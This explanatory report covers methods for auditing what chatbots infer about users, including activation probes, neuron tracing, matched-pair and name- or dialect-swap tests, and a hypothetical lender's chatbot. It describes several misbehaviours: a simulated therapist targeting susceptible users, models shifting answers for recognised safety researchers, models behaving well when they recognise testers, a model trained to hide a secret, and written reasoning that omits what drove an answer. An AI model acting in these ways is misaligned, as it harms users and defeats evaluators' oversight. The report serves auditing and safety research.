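Averaging v over many conversations gives a default user. In all three models, this user is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though the probes assign high probability only to "well-meaning". Each user's v is close to this average, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9, so only about a fifth of its squared length distinguishes one user from another.

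The kind of user a model assumes by default depends heavily on how researchers look for it. Choi and colleagues found that models assume the user is American, and when they asked for a story, the default was a woman. Holmov and colleagues think the default they found was probably shaped by the real conversations in their data. An auditor who reads "male, middle-income" from a borrower's chat should therefore run the same chat with the cues about gender and income removed. If the reading stays the same, it may reflect the model's default rather than anything about the borrower.

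The 128 numbers also don't keep every attribute separate. Within this subspace (a limited set of directions in the activations), the directions for trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, friendliness and good intent nearly coincide, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. It would therefore be hard to tell from a reading whether a borrower is hostile or just doesn't trust chatbots.

Different models arrange users in partly similar ways. When Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's user vectors to line up with another's, the second model's probes matched the first model's reading in 53% to 54% of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. That rate is too low for an auditor to rely on a probe borrowed from another model.

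### Tracing individual neurons

Probes and decoders treat a layer's activations as a whole, whereas circuit tracing looks for the few units that produce a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits made of neurons, the individual units inside each layer. They score a neuron's contribution to an answer as

s = v · ∂m/∂v

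where v is now the neuron's activation and m measures how strongly the model favours the answer. They calculate the derivative in a simplified version of the model whose nonlinear steps they have replaced with linear ones. If a neuron's activation is 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the score for "Paris", the neuron contributes 0.6.

To test a circuit, the researchers keep the chosen neurons and set all the others to their average activations, which should preserve the behaviour. They then set only the chosen neurons to their averages, which should destroy it. On a subject-verb agreement task, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers identified 23 neurons in six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

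Choi and colleagues applied this method to user attributes, using invented self-descriptions such as a user saying they can't start the day without kimchi stew. They hand-picked 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up a country's neurons while the model processed the user's message, the model was more likely to put that country in the user's biography box.

The decoder's answers followed these changes fairly closely, although its training included nothing like them. This supports the decoder more strongly than its own steering results do, because the researchers found the neurons without using it. Even the middle-layer decoder followed the changes, so a decoder that steers badly can still detect a change that affects the model.

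The method has been convincing mainly for simple tasks, and user attributes are less clear-cut. The "France" neurons may represent a topic rather than the user's identity, as with the mention of Kwanzaa. Neurons' automatic labels can also be misleading. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed to the answer when a sum ended in 7, but its label described years in discussions of American presidents. An auditor who found a neuron labelled "poverty" would therefore have to test what it does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

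### When the wording alone gives the same score

Chen and colleagues' dashboard relied on probes that were 94% to 98% accurate. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of that accuracy requires a language model by training a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Probe for reading | Probe for editing |
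|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the wording classifier's margin of error, and every editing probe scores below the classifier. Language models played the users in these conversations, following instructions that made the attribute show. The classifier partly learned how one model plays such a role. When Garg trained it on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones generated by Llama-2, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status.

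Garg proposes reporting how much of the available room a probe fills:

U = (P − F) / (C − F)

P is the probe's score, F is the floor, the score reachable from simple features of the text, and C is the ceiling, the best score possible from the full text. With a ceiling of 100%, the gender probe gained 2 of the 8 points between floor and ceiling, or about a quarter. The floor could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 94%, so the true gain may be zero.

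A model may still have a user model even if a probe is no more accurate than the floor. The activations depend only on the text and what the model learned in training, and both a model and a word counter can easily pick up an obvious cue. Garg accepts this, and concludes only that the published accuracies are not enough to show whether the model has a user model. His analysis also doesn't undermine Chen's editing results, because those are based on changes in the model's answers.

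Garg's analysis of another study gives an example of stronger evidence. Researchers had trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes reached 97%, while the wording classifier fell to 49%, no better than chance. An auditor could similarly train an income probe on conversations about shopping and test it on conversations about work. If the probe still worked and the wording classifier didn't, the model would have connected different cues to a common representation. The probes that were trained on stated gender and then ranked jobs by their share of women come close to this kind of evidence.

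Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with probes and with direct questions, but not with a classifier that uses only the wording of the text. The decoder's accuracy on true gender was 61%, low enough that a classifier based on word counts might match it.

### Probes that fail on ordinary conversations

A probe can also succeed in the laboratory but fail on the conversations an auditor cares about. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on 15,000 messages that stated an attribute before an unrelated request. One began "Hi! I don't have much money" and asked why people have to file tax returns. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common categories equally. Guessing would score about 0.34.

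| Model | Stated cues | Natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the stated cues. Holmov and colleagues take this as a sign that stated cues and ordinary conversation can produce different representations of the user.

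That may be right, but the comparison favours the second set of probes. In the natural conversations, the researchers scored both sets against the model's own multiple-choice answers, and only the second set had trained on such answers. These labels are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers reworded a question or reordered its options, the model gave its most common answer on an average of 72% to 78% of the versions. The stated-cue training data was also narrow, with four phrasings for each attribute value and 100 requests, so a probe could do well by detecting a few phrases.

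Given one natural conversation that belonged to a category and one that didn't, the probes trained on stated cues still ranked the right one higher about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is far too weak for an audit. If a probe trained on sentences like "I don't have much money" detected nothing in the lender's real chats, the lender couldn't fairly claim that its chatbot had made no inference about income.

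### What an auditor can say

Suppose an auditor reads "low income" from a model's activations when a borrower mentions payday and two late credit card payments. What she can report depends on which other tests she has done.

| Evidence | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts income better than chance | Chats with richer and poorer users leave different traces in the activations |
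| The probe also beats a wording classifier on a different kind of conversation | The model connects varied cues about income in a way that word counts don't capture |
| The reading matches what the model's answers presuppose | The reading helps predict what the model will assume about users like these |
| Steering the reading changes the loan offers, while random pushes of equal size don't and readings of other attributes stay put | The model's offers can depend on this representation |
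| A real cue changes the offer, and undoing only its effect on this representation changes the offer back | In these chats, the cue changed the offer at least partly through this representation |

An auditor doesn't have to complete the rows in order. A decoder could predict a model's assumptions well even if no one has compared it with a wording classifier, and steering could change the offers even if the probe works poorly on ordinary chats.

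Only the last row connects something a borrower wrote to an inference about her, and that inference to the offer she received. Yan and colleagues partly established this kind of connection for film recommendations, but their edits often failed or also changed the influence of other attributes. Matched pairs alone could show that the cue changes the offer, but not how.

These statements don't establish that the lender manipulated anyone or discriminated unlawfully, because a supportive offer and a pressuring one can depend on the same reading. To show that the chatbot timed its pressure to a borrower's worry, the auditor would need to read worry instead of income, track it from message to message, and show that lowering it in the model's activations at the right moment makes the chatbot stop urging the borrower to apply. If the chatbot kept urging the borrower, worry as the auditor measured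 it was probably not the trigger, but a cue the auditor hadn't looked for still could be.

If the instruments find nothing, they may have missed something. The auditor may have looked at the wrong layer, or the model may respond to a cue that no one would describe as an attribute, like the favourite colour that triggered harmful advice in the simulated therapist. The evidence that the instruments work comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. To use them on a larger commercial model, the auditor would have to retrain and recheck them, which requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

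## Testing for differential treatment from the outside

An auditor with only black-box access to the lender's chatbot can still run a matched-pair test. She writes to the chatbot as two different borrowers and compares the replies.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the auditor suspects that signs of money trouble make the chatbot more likely to urge people to apply the same day.

1. Choose a cue. One version of the message mentions that payday isn't until Friday, and the other mentions that a dentist's appointment isn't until Friday. The second version needs a filler sentence because any extra sentence can change an answer.
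2. Hold everything else fixed. Both versions ask the same question about refinancing, in a new conversation with the same settings and no stored memory.
3. Sample. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor collects many answers to each version. She also varies the refinancing question, or the result would apply to only one question.
4. Score. She decides in advance what counts as urging, and whoever scores the answers doesn't know which version produced them.
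5. Compare the two rates, and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

If 130 of 1,000 answers to the payday version urge the borrower to apply that day, compared with 100 of 1,000 answers to the dentist version, the difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.8 points. The cue probably has an effect, but the effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

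### How many answers it takes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule of thumb used for persuasion experiments becomes

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of answers to each version, p is the base rate and d is the difference to detect, again with an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level. If the chatbot normally urges 10% of borrowers to apply the same day, detecting a rise to 11% takes 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400 answers to each version. Detecting a rise to 15% takes only 576.

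The auditor often needs fewer pairs if she compares the two answers to each question directly. If D is the share of pairs in which only one answer urges the borrower to apply, she needs about 8D/d² pairs. When the two answers are unrelated, D is 18% and she still needs 14,400 pairs. But for some questions the model urges the borrower to apply whatever the cue, and for others it never does. If this brings D down to 5%, 4,000 pairs are enough. OpenAI uses a paired test of this kind, the exact McNemar test, to compare successive models in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant.

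Reading a random sample of real conversations is a much weaker way to find targeting. Suppose a chatbot singles out 2% of its users, as the simulated therapist learned to do, and half of its answers to them are harmful. Then 1% of all answers are harmful, and the chance that 100 random conversations contain even one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 300 conversations, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer rises to 95%, but the auditor would probably have only a handful of them, too few to work out whom the chatbot was targeting. If she knew the cue that triggered the behaviour, ten conversations containing it would give her a 99.9% chance of getting a harmful answer.

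### OpenAI's name-swap study

Many matched-pair tests use names as the cue, a method borrowed from research on hiring. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications and got 50% more callbacks for names like Emily and Greg than for names like Lakisha and Jamal. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

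Researchers at OpenAI sorted 1.1 million real prompts from paying ChatGPT users into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They then generated new answers to the same prompts as if the users had different first names. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which name had produced which. It decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to Mary and engineering projects to John would count as a stereotype, but it could also happen by chance. If the model gave every user either kind of project half the time, a quarter of the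 pairs would match the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated a net rate:

H = P(pair matches the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

In this example H is zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

Across random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

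They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 kinds of request chosen partly because responses to them had shown bias. The final models' bias rates were about a fifth of the earlier ones. This supports the guess that post-training restrains the use of social inferences, at least when the cue is a name. It doesn't show whether the associations remain inside the model.

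The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's average ratings for gender stereotypes (0.86), less strongly for stereotypes about Black users (0.67), and weakly for those about Hispanic users (0.34). In an earlier, even less reliable version of the test, the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received which answer. It rated almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

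In GPT-4o mini, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's stored memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. The text around that profile described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the difference.

All of these models are now old. OpenAI still reports a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety documentation, including for GPT-5.6. But Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't detect unequal treatment that depends on how people write or what they write about.

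### Dialect as the cue

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested dialect, a cue that name swaps miss. They gave 12 versions of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about each text's writer. In some pairs, the two texts had the same meaning, and none of the texts mentioned race.

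The models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in surveys of Americans' views of African Americans since 1933. "Lazy" and "stupid" were among the strongest associations in the older models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, but when Hofmann and colleagues asked them openly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive. A tester who only asked about race directly would have missed these negative associations.

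The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist, and were more likely to choose the death penalty for hypothetical defendants who used it. Texts written in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain these results.

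Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to judge the writer of a quoted text. Their results don't show how a chatbot would treat a user who writes to it in the same dialect to ask for help.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They rewrote users' own requests for medical, salary and legal advice in African American English, and also tested names, earlier conversations and plain statements of race and gender as cues. They sent 14.8 million prompts to two small open models and to GPT-5.2, which was much newer than any model Hofmann and colleagues had tested.

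### One group, several cues

If a model inferred the same thing from all four cues, each cue should have changed its answers in much the same way. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted the answer to each prompt, then correlated the shifts. The shifts from two lists of Black-associated names had a correlation of about 0.99, but those from the dialect had a correlation of only 0.49 with those from the other cues for Black users. On average, the same kind of cue produced more similar shifts across Black and White users (0.98) than different kinds of cue did within the same group (0.66).

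Tonneau and colleagues then compared the outcomes for Black and White users in each of nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, Black users did better with at least one cue and White users did better with another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Cues also gave opposite results for gender in eight of the nine. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result about which group did better in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

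These percentages don't mean that a single-cue test is wrong a third of the time. The majority of cues can be wrong about dialect speakers, for instance, if dialect changes the answers in a way that names don't. With so many prompts, the study could also detect very small differences, so some reversals may be too small to matter.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from the prompts that carried a cue for a Black user:

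| Cue | Prompts for which GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 99.3% |
| First name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list |
| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% |

If swapping names doesn't change a model's answers, the model may be treating the groups equally, or it may not have inferred a race from the names. In the salary task, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred White, after controlling for the cue and the prompt's reading level. The race the researchers tried to signal had no significant effect of its own.

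OLMo 2, one of the small models, never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black. Yet the dialect changed its answers more than any other model's and shifted outcomes by 4% to 8%. Whatever caused this, hiding the user's race from OLMo 2 wouldn't have prevented it.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with more groups and tasks. The researchers compared six cues in seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini, and collected over 10 million answers. The tasks included judging medical claims and deciding who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit. The researchers looked for differences by gender, race and age on eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons for each cue.

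When users stated the attribute in their own message, 20 of the 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between groups. When a name appeared in the system prompt, only one did. The most realistic cue, earlier conversations with real people, produced significant differences in nine comparisons. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine, and it was a different cue each time.

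Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a stated attribute as a request to take it into account. They found, for example, that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the users stated their age. Someone who says she is 58 before asking about salary may well want an answer for a 58-year-old. A test that states the attribute can therefore greatly overestimate how much inferred attributes affect a model's answers.

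When a test uses real conversations, differences in topic can be mistaken for unequal treatment of groups. Weeber and colleagues represented each group with five conversations and didn't control for their topics. With thousands of answers based on the same five conversations, a difference can be statistically significant even if it comes from what those five people happened to discuss.

Adding almost any cue also changed the answers. On the Reddit disputes, adding a cue lowered accuracy by up to seven percentage points. An auditor who compares a prompt indicating that the user is a woman with a prompt that has no cue could therefore mistake the effect of extra text for unequal treatment.

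In the lender's case, the auditor should start with cues that borrowers actually provide, such as the name on the account, their dialect or a mention of payday. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, along with the range. An average could hide that a chatbot treats dialect speakers badly if it treats everyone with a Black-associated name well.

### When the model recognises the user

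The cues in these tests indicate a user's group, but a model can also recognise an individual. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce tested the consequences in *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026). They define "user awareness" as a model's ability to infer who it is talking to and use that inference.

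They gave Claude 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, including 23 safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the well-known ones
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general public

Each identity consisted of an email address and a short memory file with a name and a job. The same requests, about 100 for each of four tasks, were sent under every identity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did everything else.

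None of the model's tasks depended on who was asking. It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality. It also estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful, such as how to stage a convincing hoax for educational purposes.

| Outcome | Well-known AI people compared with the general public |
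|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving the problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade, out of 10 | 0.11 points lower |
| Outright refusals | Similar on average |
| Use of written reasoning on borderline requests | 10 percentage points higher |

The shifts in confidence and grades were small but highly significant. Invented people with the same employers shifted the results in the same direction but by less, so the employer explains only part of the effect. Fame alone doesn't explain it either, because celebrities had almost no effect on confidence in a repeat of the dilemma task with reasoning switched off.

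The effects for a few people were much larger than the averages. Safety researchers made up 8 of the 10 identities with the largest overall shifts, although they were only 23 of the 280. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemma task fell by 5 percentage points, nearly eight standard deviations from the general public. Claude was also less suspicious of her borderline requests, by 7.3 points on average. It was 14 points more suspicious of those from the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that readers can't infer anything about the named people's conduct from these results, and they found no evidence that any of them had sought special treatment.

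Individual results for suspicion are less precise than those for confidence. Askell's published email address reduced suspicion by 11 points, while an address constructed from her employer's domain reduced it by 3.3. With about 100 requests per identity, chance alone gives these figures a standard deviation of about 2.8 points.

To find out whether this was specific to Claude, the researchers tested 24 models from six families on the dilemma and grading tasks. This time they compared Askell with four invented users, two with Anthropic addresses and two with Gmail. Twenty-two of the 24 models expressed lower confidence to Askell than to the Gmail users, and the drop was significant in 16. Most models also gave lower grades when she was the user. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction.

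Repeating the test with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, produced similar average shifts on three of the tasks, but the shifts for individual identities differed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect, and Askell came 45th. The comparison of 24 models used Askell, who had the largest effect on Claude, so it may underestimate the effect in other model families.

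### Reading the reasoning doesn't reveal it

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning doesn't reliably show an auditor when a model is treating a user differently. The newest GPT and Claude models tested mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning texts, although their answers still changed with it. The rate was higher in some older models, at 64% for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

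For closed models, the researchers sometimes had only a summary of the reasoning, which could have left out mentions of the user. But the effect doesn't seem to depend much on reasoning, since about 80% of the average drop in confidence in the dilemma task remained with reasoning switched off.

### Why invented users can miss it

If a model's behaviour depends on what it learned about a particular person in training, an auditor can't trigger that behaviour with an invented name, however many answers they collect. Giving the invented person a real employer supplies only part of the cue. Zhong and colleagues warn that results from the many AI evaluations that use made-up people and companies may not apply to users the model recognises.

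Auditors can still detect some of the effect with invented identities. The second-largest shift in GLM-5.2 came from an invented man with an address at Redwood Research, a real AI safety organisation. Describing an invented user's expertise also lowered Claude's confidence, but probably through a somewhat different process. With these descriptions, Claude mentioned the user or the possibility of a test much more often, and more than half of the effect disappeared when Claude answered without reasoning.

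An auditor could ask well-known people for permission to use their identities, but she can't test everyone a model might recognise. Her own identity could also affect the results, because a language model she uses to score answers may give lower grades if her account shows that she is a known safety researcher. This should matter less for a matched-pair comparison, because in the study the shift was fairly even across most answers, so much of it would cancel out.

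The effects that Zhong and colleagues found were not obviously harmful. They mostly measured statements and grades in response to fixed prompts, and they chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Some more objective tasks had shown none. They worry that similar behaviour could later become harmful, for example if a model hid its abilities from its evaluators or manipulated someone powerful.

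### Working back from choices to a profile

Li and colleagues work backwards from an assistant's repeated choices to the stored profile. Their method, published in September 2026, uses only ordinary requests and never asks the assistant about its memory.

Suppose someone's assistant recommends only vegetarian restaurants when the request didn't mention diet. The method is to treat "vegetarian" as a hypothesis and repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs. The next step is to ask the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis, while a meat-heavy menu counts against it. The method keeps only claims that have enough support and no contradiction.

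On four benchmarks, this method scored more than six times as high as the best competing method at recovering stored information. It also worked on three commercial memory services. Filtering the assistant's replies left much of the information recoverable, and stricter controls made the assistant less useful to its owner.

Li and colleagues present the method as an attack on privacy, but a user could apply it to her own assistant. If she has deleted a memory about her debts, she could check whether the information still affects its suggestions by asking separately for hotels, restaurants and birthday presents, without naming a budget. She would need to compare the answers with those from a fresh account, because the assistant may suggest cheap options to everyone. If her account kept getting cheaper suggestions for all three, the assistant would probably still be using information about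 her debts, perhaps from an old chat she hadn't deleted.

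## What each kind of audit can detect

An auditor of the lender's chatbot could have three kinds of evidence: readings of its activations, its answers to matched pairs of messages, and the reasoning it writes before it answers. These can support different conclusions. A probe of the activations might indicate that a borrower has a low income, even though the chatbot makes identical offers to poor and rich borrowers and never mentions money in its written reasoning. The table compares the three methods on five things that could be true of the chatbot.

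| What is true of the chatbot | Internal reading | Matched-pair test | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It infers low income, but the offer stays the same | Detects the inference. The auditor could mistake it for unequal treatment, because a probe reads the same whether or not later layers use the attribute. | Correctly finds no difference, but can't show that the inference exists. | Usually shows nothing, because there is no difference to explain. |
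| It infers low income, and this changes the offer | Detects the link only if editing the inference changes the offer back. | Detects the change, but not its cause. | Often misses it, because a model can write a plausible reason that leaves income out. |
| The word "payday" changes the offer without any inference about income | Can mislead, because the word may also shift the income reading. | Detects the change. The auditor may wrongly blame income unless she varies the wording. | Helps little, because a model may not report that a word influenced it. |
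| It harms 2% of borrowers | Can search every logged chat for a suspected trait, but misses a trigger nobody looked for. | Works well if the auditor knows the cue, and otherwise will probably miss the behaviour. | Software can search millions of texts, but the model may present the harm as good for the borrower. |
| It recognises the auditor and behaves well | Can detect the recognition, and can also examine chats with real borrowers. | Fails, because the chatbot behaves well in both versions. | A mention of testing is a useful warning, but its absence isn't reassuring. |

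The methods are more useful together. To separate income from wording, the auditor could add a message that says "my brother's payday isn't until Friday". If the chatbot urges this borrower to apply as often as it urges one who mentions her own payday, the word "payday" is probably responsible. The control is imperfect because a brother who is short of money may suggest that his family is too. The auditor could also try a cue with different words, such as a visit to a food bank. If that cue has the same effect as the borrower's own payday and the brother's payday has none, income is the better explanation.

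An auditor looking for harm to a rare group can use an internal reading to choose which chats to check. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives harmful answers to half of the 2% of users who are susceptible. A random sample of 30 chats has a 26% chance of containing a harmful answer. If a probe for worry ranks the chats, and the top 5% include 80% of those with susceptible users, then 16% of answers in that top 5% are harmful. A random sample of 30 chats from it has a 99.5% chance of containing one. The probe can be quite inaccurate about individuals and still save the auditor a lot of work. It won't help if the trigger for harmful answers has nothing to do with worry.

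An auditor needs to check separately whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask a decoder whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, giving the two options in both orders in case the decoder favours the one it read last. The auditor could ask the same question about her own test messages, then run the model on logged chats with real borrowers, in which she plays no part.

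### Three methods on the same hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used all three methods on one task. They gave models real information-technology résumés, changed only the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant. The profile here is of the applicant, not the user, but the problem for an auditor is the same.

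In a simple version of Karvonen and Marks's test, which included an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models treated the groups almost equally. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and 15 points with a single version.

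The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, so an auditor who tested only for worse treatment of these groups would have missed them. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing those phrases left the gaps about the same.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning didn't reveal its bias. The model selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision depended on the name for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

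Asking for reasoning can also change the behaviour the auditor wants to study. With Meta's details, the gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to give reasons before deciding. It came back when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who switched on reasoning to read it could therefore have cleared a model that was biased in ordinary use.

### What the internal edit adds

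Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the four open models with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the unit-length direction that separates the two groups, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages along u. If applicants with White-associated names averaged 6 on this direction and those with Black-associated names averaged 2, the edit would set every applicant to 4. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer. The gaps were then usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

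The edit did little other damage. Where a model had been unbiased, its average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. Simply deleting the direction had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, and an auditor could easily have mistaken that for the removal of the bias.

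Another test helps show whether race or wording caused the gaps. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap too, even though they had found the race direction using names in a separate set of invented scenarios. "Morehouse" and "Jamal" share no wording, so their effects probably pass through some shared representation. That representation might be broader than race, because a college also signals prestige and region.

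This is better evidence than the film recommendations, because the edit worked across cues and didn't have to be extremely strong. But the scenarios mostly lacked job descriptions, which a real recruiter would supply. Karvonen and Marks also couldn't edit the commercial models, so they had only outside evidence of bias in those.

### Recovering a gender the model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues tested whether an auditor could uncover information that a model uses but denies having. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to assume that every user was a woman, or that every user was a man. The training data included 500 questions with answers suited to one gender. For example, one version recommended 18 mg of iron a day and the other 8 mg. The rest of the data included conversations that taught the model to refuse to answer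 when users asked about their own gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model that made one guess per conversation. It received the user's message, the reply and sometimes further evidence. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Evidence for the auditor | Ordinary questions | Attempts to extract the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Message and reply only | 52% | 50% |
| Also words decoded from a middle layer | 68% | 66% |
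| Also descriptions of active internal features | 85% | 87% |
| Also a reply the model had to complete | Not tested | 95% |
| Also a user's message the model had to complete | Not tested | 98% |

The feature descriptions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, which researchers label. The auditor scored 50% when given the same kind of descriptions from the original Gemma, which had no secret, so its success with the retrained model came from what the new training had added.

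The best methods did not need the model's activations. The researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is", or had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it often revealed the secret. Chen and colleagues had used the same method to get a model to state a user's gender for their dashboard. Access to a model's internals is therefore not always better. But the ordinary questions rarely made gender relevant, and for those questions the reply alone was nearly useless to the auditor, while the activations were informative.

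Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later trained a decoder on a wide mixture of tasks and tested it on the gender models and two other kinds of secret-keeping model. It beat the earlier internal methods on all three kinds and matched or beat the best outside method on two. But a more narrowly trained decoder identified the gender correctly 91% of the time with its best training setting and only 65% with the next best. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their decoder often guesses wrong and gives answers even when its confidence is low.

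In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) did slightly better without training a decoder. Their software built a gender direction from pairs of sentences and applied it to the difference between the altered model and the original. It was right 94% of the time without access to any replies, compared with 91% for the decoder and 72% for a sparse autoencoder. An auditor can use this method only if she also has the original model.

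These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than auditing a lender. The auditor knew the secret was the user's gender, which left only two possible answers. The gender was also the same for every user, so the experiments show that auditors can recover a fixed assumption, but not that they can recover what a model infers about one borrower from her remarks.

### Why a reading alone can't show manipulation

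A chatbot has to distinguish worried borrowers from calm ones if it is to treat them differently, whether it comforts the worried ones or pressures them. Finding a representation of worry therefore can't show which it does. For an auditor choosing between the two explanations,

new odds of exploitation = old odds × P(reading | exploits) / P(reading | protects)

If a probe would detect worry in 95% of the relevant chats under either explanation, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Detecting worry is still evidence against a third possibility, that the chatbot doesn't track worry at all.

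A model's inference that a user is ill-intentioned can protect people. When Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and shifted its inference about the user from ill-intentioned towards well-meaning, without changing the requests, refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random shifts of the same size had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's inferred gender. A developer who removed the inference of bad intent would make the model treat users more equally but also make it more dangerous. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing a model's response to childlike cues could also remove age-appropriate recommendations along with the stereotypes.

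To tell exploitation from protection, an auditor has to check how the answers change with the model's inference about the user, and whether editing that inference reverses the change. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot urges 30% of worried borrowers and 10% of calm ones to apply the same day. When the auditor weakens the model's representation of worry in the worried borrowers' chats, the rate falls to 12%, which removes 18 of the 20 points of difference. If random edits of equal size leave the rate near 30%, most of the difference depends on the edited representation.

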